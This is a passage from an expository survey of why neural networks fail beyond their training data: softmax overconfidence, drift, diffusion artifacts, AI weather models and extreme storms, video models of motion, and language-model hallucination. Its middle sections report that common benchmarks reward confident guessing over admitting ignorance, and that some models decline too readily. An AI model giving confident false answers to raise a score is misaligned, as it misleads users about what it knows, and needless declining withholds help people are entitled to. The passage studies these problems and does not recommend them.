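A margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of 10 gives 99.995%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) combines this formula with the fact that every score of a ReLU network changes in a straight line in the outermost region. Multiplying an input there by five makes the margin about five times as large, apart from a constant term. An 88% confidence then rises to 99.995%, although the new input need not resemble the winning class any more than the old one did. As the input keeps growing, the probability of one class approaches 100%.

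The theorem has four conditions:

- The scores must be piecewise linear functions of the input, as in networks with ReLU units and no curved operations before softmax.
- In each region, no two classes may have scores that depend on the input in exactly the same way. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak.
- The result holds for almost every direction, so there may be rare exceptions.
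- The input must be able to grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images, though a search can still find noise images that a classifier labels with high confidence.

A common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a fixed number, called the temperature. This can improve calibration on familiar data, but it can't stop the margin between scores from growing as inputs move farther out. Dividing by 5 reduces a margin of 10 to 2, but an input about five times farther out raises it to 10 again.

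Other classifiers become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the input's closeness to training examples. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero and each of $K$ classes receives a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues tried to bring ordinary image classifiers closer to this behavior by filling half of each training batch with noise images and rewarding equal probabilities on them. In a stronger version, the training program first searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence, then lowers the confidence there. This made classifiers much less confident on noise and on unrelated kinds of images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

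Training on unusual examples does not lower confidence at every distance from the data, however. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) show a classifier that became less confident just outside the data after such training, but was confident again farther out. They add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its score from the squares of the numbers that produce the other scores. If an ordinary score grows with distance $t$ like $2t$ and the extra one like $0.1t^2$, the ordinary score is larger at $t = 10$, by 20 to 10, but the extra score is larger at $t = 100$, by 1,000 to 200. They proved that, with this extra class, the probability of an ordinary class cannot approach 100% far from the data.

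They also note that layer normalization, a step in most transformers that rescales the numbers inside the network, keeps the scores within limits. The probability then can't come arbitrarily close to 100%, but it can still be very high, because a margin of only 10 gives a probability of 99.995%.

Another popular check is to compare several separately trained networks, which are expected to disagree beyond the range of the training data. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a center. A model that recovered the exact rule could identify 56.3% of the questions far from the training data as having a definite answer. Groups of deep networks were confidently wrong on those same questions. Measures that treat distance from the data as uncertainty ranked these questions as the most doubtful, although the training data already determined their answers.

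### When predictions drift to a constant

Networks with many inputs often make more cautious predictions as the inputs become less familiar, in contrast to the pattern Hein and colleagues describe. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a small model could distinguish it from the training data. The more unfamiliar the set, the closer the predictions came to a single constant, usually near the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of image, that prediction is a 10% probability for each class.

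The drift comes from a mismatch between the unfamiliar input and the learned weights. Each layer responds strongly to patterns that were useful in training. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of them, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that these constants alone produced roughly the best answer possible without using the input. In networks that also predicted their own margin of error, that margin widened on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift does not simply make outputs smaller.

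The two patterns differ partly because "far from the data" can mean two things. Hein and colleagues multiply an input until its values are enormous. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, study unfamiliar images whose pixel values stay within the normal range. In tests they cite, using low softmax confidence to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones scored 75% to 99%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

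But the drift doesn't always happen. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit and gave it pictures of clothing. In four examples, its confidence was 99%, 68%, 56% and 61%. For a network trained on clothing and shown digits, the four figures were 88%, 60%, 100% and nearly 100%. Based on their measurements, they attribute such failures less to straight-line extrapolation than to overlap, where an unfamiliar picture and a familiar one produce much the same numbers in the last layer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

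Rocha and colleagues therefore claim the straight-line pattern only for networks that predict quantities without an upper limit and have no normalization. Drift is more likely when a network has many inputs and normalization or softmax restricts its output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues say they can't yet predict exactly when drift will happen or how far it will go.

Whether the constant is a safe answer depends on what the network predicts. Kang, Setlur and colleagues compared two ways to train a classifier for a task that pays 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns an average of

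$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 9 \times (-4)}{10} = -3.5 \text{ points}$$

As images became less familiar, a network trained to predict the points for each choice gave values closer to −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so it declined more often. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

When a network's prediction for a physical quantity drifts to a constant, the result can be physically impossible. A falling object's average fall distance over the first 2 s is about 6.5 m. A network that drifted to this average at 4 s would place the object 13 m higher than it was at 2 s. Rocha and colleagues add that a constant in the middle of the normal range can be more dangerous than a steadily growing error, because it looks less suspicious.

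### Impossible images from familiar inputs

Diffusion models can produce impossible images even though their input, random noise, is of the same kind as in training.

One source of error is blending. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) finds that diffusion models often mix two neighboring "modes", or separate clusters of real examples, and generate images that real data would almost never contain. For example, if one image shows a ball to the left of a post and another shows it to the right, mixing their pixels could produce two half-transparent balls.

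A case with a single number shows how a smooth function can produce such mixtures. Suppose the only real values are −1 and +1, equally common, and the network must recover the real value from a noisy version $y$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best estimate is

$$\tanh(y / 0.1^2) = \tanh(100y)$$

At $y = 0.05$ this is 0.9999, almost exactly +1, which is one of the two real values. The correct function therefore jumps sharply from −1 to +1 around zero. A network that learned the gentler curve $\tanh(5y)$ would do nearly as well in training, because noisy values at this stage almost never fall near zero. But if an earlier step of generation leaves a value at 0.05, the gentler curve gives 0.24, which matches neither real value.

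Networks also make errors when they rely too much on nearby detail. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) traces wrong numbers of fingers and limbs to the last steps of generation, when the networks it studied work out each part of a picture from an area less than about 5 pixels wide. A patch can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere in the picture. A theory based on this locality reproduced the outputs of trained models image by image, including such mistakes.

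*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in pictures of symbols. Each training image contained four handwritten digits, and the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. The researchers kept 200 of the 670 valid combinations out of training. A U-Net, a common type of diffusion network, drew clear digits, but only 20.6% of its images obeyed the rule. A transformer reached about 90%, almost entirely by repeating combinations from its training data. For both networks, valid new combinations made up less than 0.5% of the output.

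They explain the failure by the fact that knowing one digit gives almost no help in predicting any other single digit, so early in training each network learns to draw every digit from its own part of the picture. The transformer went through the same stage even though it could connect distant parts, which suggests that the tendency comes from training as well as from design. In another test, a U-Net had to draw 16 parentheses with an even number of each kind. Its drawings followed this rule half the time, the rate expected from random choice.

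Physical laws also connect separate parts of a scene, so the same habit could produce two convincing balls in an impossible collision.

### Weather models without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation in a real physical system by removing the strongest storms from a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by taking each prediction as its next input. Its training data came from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015.

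The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five training sets:

- all the data;
- the data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- a set of the same reduced size that kept all the strong storms;
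- the data without strong storms in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa. Each network made forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

Networks trained on strong storms predicted most of the strengthening, though they tended to make the storms too weak. Those trained without such examples predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and Sun and colleagues write that the model did this while "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". Networks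 trained on a smaller dataset that included strong storms did about as well as those trained on all the data, so the loss of data alone can't explain the failure.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the weakness. All three versions had similar accuracy on global weather and on weaker storms, and the networks trained without strong storms predicted storm tracks about as well as those trained on everything. Sun and colleagues describe these networks' intensity forecasts as returning toward intensities from the training data, which is closer to the drift that Kang, Setlur and colleagues observed than to a line that continues too far.

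These networks' training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of Category 5 cyclones. These storms did not help, probably because they get their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water vapor releases.

Training on strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all the tested storms there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in that region than networks trained without strong tropical storms anywhere. So FourCastNet could generalize from strong cyclones in one region to those in another, but not from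 weak cyclones to strong ones.

The transfer doesn't show that the network learned the underlying physics. In a real cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the effects of circular motion and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the center, even after training on all the data. The networks trained on strong examples predicted the storms' growth much better than those trained without them, but their winds and pressures were no more consistent with each other.

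Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, and newer models do better on some extremes. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated three models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The best of them, FGN, predicted storm location better than the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025. But its predicted peak winds were too weak, and the spread of its forecasts was not well calibrated. After the researchers adjusted for the weak winds, the relation between wind and pressure matched the reference data.

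Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that these models forecast record-breaking heat better than the European system in every region and at every forecast length they examined. They attribute many earlier poor results to comparisons of single forecasts that aimed at different quantities. *Beyond the record* (2026) likewise reports that AI models forecast most variables better than leading physics-based systems, even when values exceed local records.

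However, a local record can fall within the range of a global model's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest amount for the region in their training data. The models may have learned from comparable rain elsewhere, much as strong storms in one ocean helped FourCastNet in another. The 2026 evaluations tested models trained on data that included strong storms and heat waves from around the world, so they don't repeat the experiment of removing every strong example.

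## The view that training and scoring reward confident guessing

A little-known person's birthday doesn't follow from any general rule, so if the date is missing from a language model's training text, neither causal knowledge nor a better-shaped function can supply it. Models often give a date anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but the correct date is in autumn.

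Each date looked certain on its own, but the answers disagreed, so the model was not confident in the sense of giving the same answer consistently. Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two steps. Fitting a model to text makes it generate some false statements even if the text contains none. Later training fails to remove them because most tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know".

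### Generating true statements and recognizing them

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. According to Kalai and colleagues, a base model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will generate some false ones.

To make this exact, they turn the model into a classifier and give it an imaginary test. Half the test consists of true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half consists of false statements chosen at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then the share of false statements in the model's own output is

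$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of true statements. The last term, $\delta$, is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the source that they make up.

Suppose a source mentions 100 people equally often, always with their birthdays. Pairing each person with every day of a 365-day year gives 100 true statements and 100 × 364 = 36,400 false ones. A model has memorized 80 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements a probability of 1%. It doesn't know the other 20 birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 20 × 365 = 7,300 possible statements about those people.

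1. Each of those 7,300 statements has a probability of about 0.00274%, just below the threshold of 0.00275%. The classifier rejects them all, including the 20 true ones.
2. The 20 true statements make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.10. The classifier makes no other mistakes.
3. The 80 accepted statements have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the source, so $\delta$ is 0.
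4. The bound is therefore 0.20 − 0.003 − 0, or about 19.7%.

The model's real error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%. None of these errors is about causes, and the model's probabilities are the best possible given its training data. It assigns each doubtful date a tiny probability, unlike the classifiers whose confidence grows far from their training data. But when it generates text it must pick one date, and the resulting sentence looks the same as one with a memorized date.

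The same model could avoid every false statement by moving the missing 20% to the 80 birthdays it has memorized. Then $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the floor would disappear. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the more extreme case of a model that always answers "I don't know", which is never wrong but has a $\delta$ close to 1. Pretraining discourages both solutions. Whenever $\delta$ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements by the same factor would reduce the prediction loss, so a well-trained base model should have a small $\delta$.

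Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums on a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text very badly.

### Facts that appear only once

A method from Alan Turing can estimate how many facts a model lacks, based on its training data. Suppose a model has read ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two local people. If each statement is removed in turn, the other nine don't mention the same person in two cases out of ten. About 20% of new statements from this source should therefore concern someone the model has not read about. The share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else, here two in ten, is called the singleton rate.

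Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their work in *Nature*, turn the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ into a floor on errors. For any learning method and $N$ training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

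where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the floor is about 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. For very large datasets it approaches the singleton rate itself. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

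The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing birthdays as if they were chosen at random after training ended. That choice wouldn't change the trained model, so the model's answers can't depend on the correct dates.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements. Real text does, which should raise the error rate further.
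- Each question has one correct answer, with one way to write it. The answers are random, and knowing some of them gives no help with the others.
- The model later meets questions from the same source as its training examples, in the same proportions.
- The floor is useful only if $\delta$ is small.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text does not remove the floor on errors. If the source answers a question about a date with "I don't know" 30% of the time, a calibrated base model that has never read the answer will also decline 30% of the time and otherwise pick a date at random. It has learned how often people decline, but not to decline whenever it lacks the answer.

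Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models on film facts and varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller increase is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

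They then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies and tried to reduce errors by making the models less well calibrated. In one test on T5-small, 27.65% of the facts appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%, because the model concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The results fit the theory, but the models were far smaller than commercial ones, and two of the researchers who proposed the theory reviewed the paper.

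### What a guess is worth

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This post-training could teach it to decline when it lacks an answer. The argument's second step concerns the scores developers try to raise.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is worth nothing. The same holds for any chance above zero, so a model that wants the highest score should never decline. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, the guess is worth

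$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 3 = -2.6$$

and declining is much better.

For a general penalty $L$ and a chance $p$ of being right, guessing is worth $p - (1-p)L$. This is positive only if $p$ exceeds a threshold $t$, where

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) points out that this rule rescales one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may reject an input. Kalai and colleagues also propose that each question state the threshold and penalty, as some school exams do, and that widely used tests adopt this scoring, since developers give less attention to separate tests of hallucination.

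Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an invented answer can still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

The scoring rule changes how two OpenAI models rank on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2. When told to guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower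 accuracy in the first test came from declining questions.

Better models would reduce the problem but not end it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some real questions can't be answered, however large the model or good its search tools. On those questions, a test that counts only right answers still favors guessing.

### Calibration before and after post-training

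If post-training rewards guessing, it should leave models more confident than their accuracy justifies. The best-known example is GPT-4 (2023), whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that post-training can raise accuracy while harming calibration. *BaseCal* (2026) also attributes systematic overconfidence to post-training and uses signals from the base model to correct it.

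*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the difference. It predicts that ordinary pretraining calibrates a model over the meanings of its answers as well as over individual words. If 60% of the model's sampled answers to a question share a meaning, that meaning should be right about 60% of the time. The prediction holds for familiar kinds of question where the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which uses a different loss, but the theory doesn't rule out good calibration there.

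Part of the cause may lie in training rewards rather than public tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network called a reward model scores each answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. But scoring does not explain everything, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also cites a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

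The confidence models state in words can be far from their accuracy. In *BAS* (2026), the average gap on SimpleQA was typically 60 to 90 percentage points. Adjusting the stated confidence to match accuracy on a separate set of questions reduced the gap to a few points. This adjustment makes the reported confidence more useful, but the false answers remain unless someone uses the new figures to withhold them.

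This sense of calibration differs from that of $\delta$, which compares only the total probability a model gives to the statements it accepts with those statements' share of the source. A model that declined every doubtful question would have a large $\delta$, yet its confidence in the answers it gave could be perfectly accurate. Kalai and colleagues can therefore recommend better-judged confidence and still expect a model that never hallucinates to be poorly calibrated as measured by $\delta$.

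### What happens when the score changes

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce false answers in four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined to answer. In the ordinary version of the test, this check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but it also removed some right ones.

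In a second version, the instructions offered half credit for declining to answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, because subtracting half a point from every outcome and doubling the result gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy for the ordinary version and the rescaled score for the second.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with stated credit | Score with stated credit and check |
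|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone but adopt it for all four based on the second score. Stating the rule also helped by itself. When Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty to answers from the ordinary version, GPT-5 scored only 0.05 and Grok 4 only 0.02.

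The models still guessed too often when errors were heavily penalized. With stated thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same problem on harder tests, where models kept answering despite high uncertainty as the penalty rose. Adding an instruction to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference.

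A prompt's wording can matter more than the confidence threshold it sets. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a required confidence of 100%. Models can also decline too readily. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of items when it needed only 10% confidence to answer.

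These experiments changed the instructions given to finished models. Changing the reward during training is a stronger test of the explanation, and the results so far are mixed. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Wu and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and the trained model's decisions still did not respond to it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, these models did better than a fixed cutoff applied from outside, but a single model trained to handle every penalty responded only weakly to the penalty.

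A score can reward good judgment only if the model has some basis for judging whether it is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a threshold rule for both training and testing, notes that the rule "does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success". So there is good evidence that common scores favor guessing, but weaker evidence that new scores alone would stop it.

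### Which wrong answer comes out

The theory predicts how often a model will be wrong, but does not distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. In the proof, a calibrated model chooses among the possible dates at random. Real errors are often less random. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the others invented titles about interactive machine learning and learning to play games.

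All three titles suit a computer scientist in Kalai's field. The reward for guessing can explain why the chatbots gave a title at all, but their choice of these particular titles must have another explanation, such as learned associations between words. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, in a related simplification, their analysis does not distinguish large errors from small ones.

### Birthdays and laws of motion

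The singleton bound also does little to explain physical errors. Suppose a thousand training videos each show a ball rolling at a different speed. Every speed appears exactly once, so a count would give a singleton rate of 100%. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, but the outcomes in these videos are not independent, because all the balls obey the same law. A network that learned this law would correctly predict how a ball moves at a new speed.

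Kalai and colleagues have a reply to this objection, because only their singleton bound requires arbitrary facts. Their first inequality covers any kind of error. When the facts follow a pattern, they attribute mistakes to "poor models", which either can't represent the pattern or haven't fitted it well. Their example is a model that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must continue both in the same way. If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

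More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word in four pieces rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word first and correctly counted one D.

The same reply applies to invented references. Books and articles usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet references to them have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

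The reply keeps the inequality general, but the inequality then leaves much unexplained. A video model that can't distinguish possible from impossible motion will generate some of both, but the reason it can't may be missing state, an unsuitable design or the shape of the function it learned. The inequality also measures errors on inputs from the same source as the training data, while the ball that reversed was slower than any in its model's training data. Kalai and colleagues list such changes of input as a further cause of error but don't derive a bound for them.

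Scoring has even less to do with the reversing ball. Changing the scoring can discourage guessing only if the model can decline to answer. The video model had no way to decline, so it would have produced a complete video whatever the penalty for a wrong one.

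## Do models trained on motion learn laws or copy examples?

Researchers have studied mistakes like the reversing ball mostly with simulated motion, where they know the exact law behind every training example. Good predictions near those examples don't show which rule a model has learned, so researchers also test it on cases they left out of training.

### Balls outside the training range

Kang and colleagues used a two-dimensional physics simulator to make videos of three kinds of motion: a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a thrown ball falling along a curve. For each kind, they trained models of three sizes on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. The part of each model that predicts motion started from random weights, so it could not have learned about motion from other footage.

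They measured the average difference between a ball's velocity in the generated video and its velocity in the simulator. For rolling balls with familiar speeds and sizes, the largest of the three models had an error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos. The simulator's own videos had an error of 0.010 when measured with the same software, so the model's videos were almost as accurate. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, more than 35 times as large.

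More data and larger models reduced the error inside the training range but not outside it. For the medium-sized model, the error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger model with 456 million parameters did no better. This fits the view that examples inside a range do little to determine the learned function beyond it.

The models could fill small gaps within the range of their training data. In one test, the training balls were either slow (1 to 1.25 units) or fast (3.75 to 4 units). When a test ball had a speed between these ranges, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down toward one of them. With a narrower gap, it got most of the missing speeds right. Including some middle speeds also helped, even when the total number of videos stayed the same. In collisions, the models handled missing combinations of speeds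 well if the training data included combinations around them, but made large errors on combinations outside the training range.

### Copying the nearest training case

The reversing ball appeared when Kang and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets. In one, every ball moved from left to right at 2.5 to 4 units. The other also included mirror images, so balls moved in both directions. They tested both models on balls moving at 1 to 2.5 units. The model trained without mirror images kept the slow balls moving to the right, but at speeds biased toward those in its training data, much like the rule with a minimum speed of 2.5. The model trained with mirror images sometimes sent a slow ball back to the left.

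No training video showed a ball reversing direction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model imitates the training case that best matches its input, and that the best match for a slow ball is sometimes a mirrored video. The model would then join the start of one possible motion to the continuation of another, producing an impossible one.

Speed and direction alone can't explain this match. A ball moving right at 1 unit differs in velocity by 1.5 units from the slowest rightward balls in training and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward ones. If the model does match cases, it must sometimes give more weight to something else in the frames. Kang and colleagues inferred the matching from the model's outputs and did not trace it inside the network.

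To find out which features count most when a model matches new input to its training examples, the researchers trained models on data in which two features always went together. In one test, every training ball was red and every training square was blue. When given three frames of a blue ball, the model immediately turned it into a blue square. It likewise turned red squares into red balls, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 test cases. In another test, all small training objects were red and all large ones were blue. When given small blue or large red objects, the model changed the object's size and kept its color in all 202 cases.

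When two features conflicted, the model kept one and changed the other. Comparing every pair gave a consistent order of priority: color, size, velocity, shape. Shape came last, which Kang and colleagues think may be why video models often fail to preserve the shapes of objects.

In the test with balls and squares, the network's inductive bias favored the rule that red objects are round over the rule that objects keep their shape. Adding videos of red squares to the training data could correct this.

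### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale helped much more when the test required new combinations of familiar things. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, and the objects fell and collided. Of the 70 possible combinations, Kang and colleagues reserved ten for testing and asked people to mark generated videos that broke physical laws.

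A model trained on six combinations produced abnormal videos in 67% of tests with new combinations. The rate fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. On familiar combinations, it was 2% or 3% throughout. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on 60 combinations produced abnormal videos in 24% of tests with new ones.

The number of training videos rose from 600,000 to 6 million as the number of combinations grew, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. However, a hundredfold increase in videos of rolling balls had brought no steady improvement outside the training range, which suggests that variety mattered more.

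The model can't have been replaying whole training videos in these tests. In a simpler experiment, the training videos showed either a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When both objects moved in a test, the model animated both correctly. It could combine parts of different examples, which gives the right result when the parts don't interact or when training has covered their interactions.

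### The inductive bias probe

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler's laws do, also learns Newton's law of gravitation.

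Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. To test what the network had learned, they developed an "inductive bias probe", which teaches a trained network a new task from a few examples and observes how it generalizes. Many functions fit a few examples, so the one the network learns shows which inputs it treats as alike. If it has learned the state of the solar system, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state.

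One of their simpler tests shows the procedure. A marker starts on the first of five squares in a row, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second square. A network first learns to predict the next move in such sequences. The probe then has four steps:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
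2. Train the network further on a small set of sequences, each with the label of its final square.
3. Have the network label new sequences.
4. Repeat this many times with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.

Vafa and colleagues say a network respects state if it gives the same label to sequences that end on the same square. To distinguish state, it must also not keep giving the same label to sequences that end on different squares. Both measures are necessary because a network that labeled everything 0 would score perfectly on the first.

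The transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal, but it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a summary forward from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

### A different law for each sample

In the orbit experiment, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a model that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

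They also trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using 10,000 solar systems. They then ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula. Two of them were

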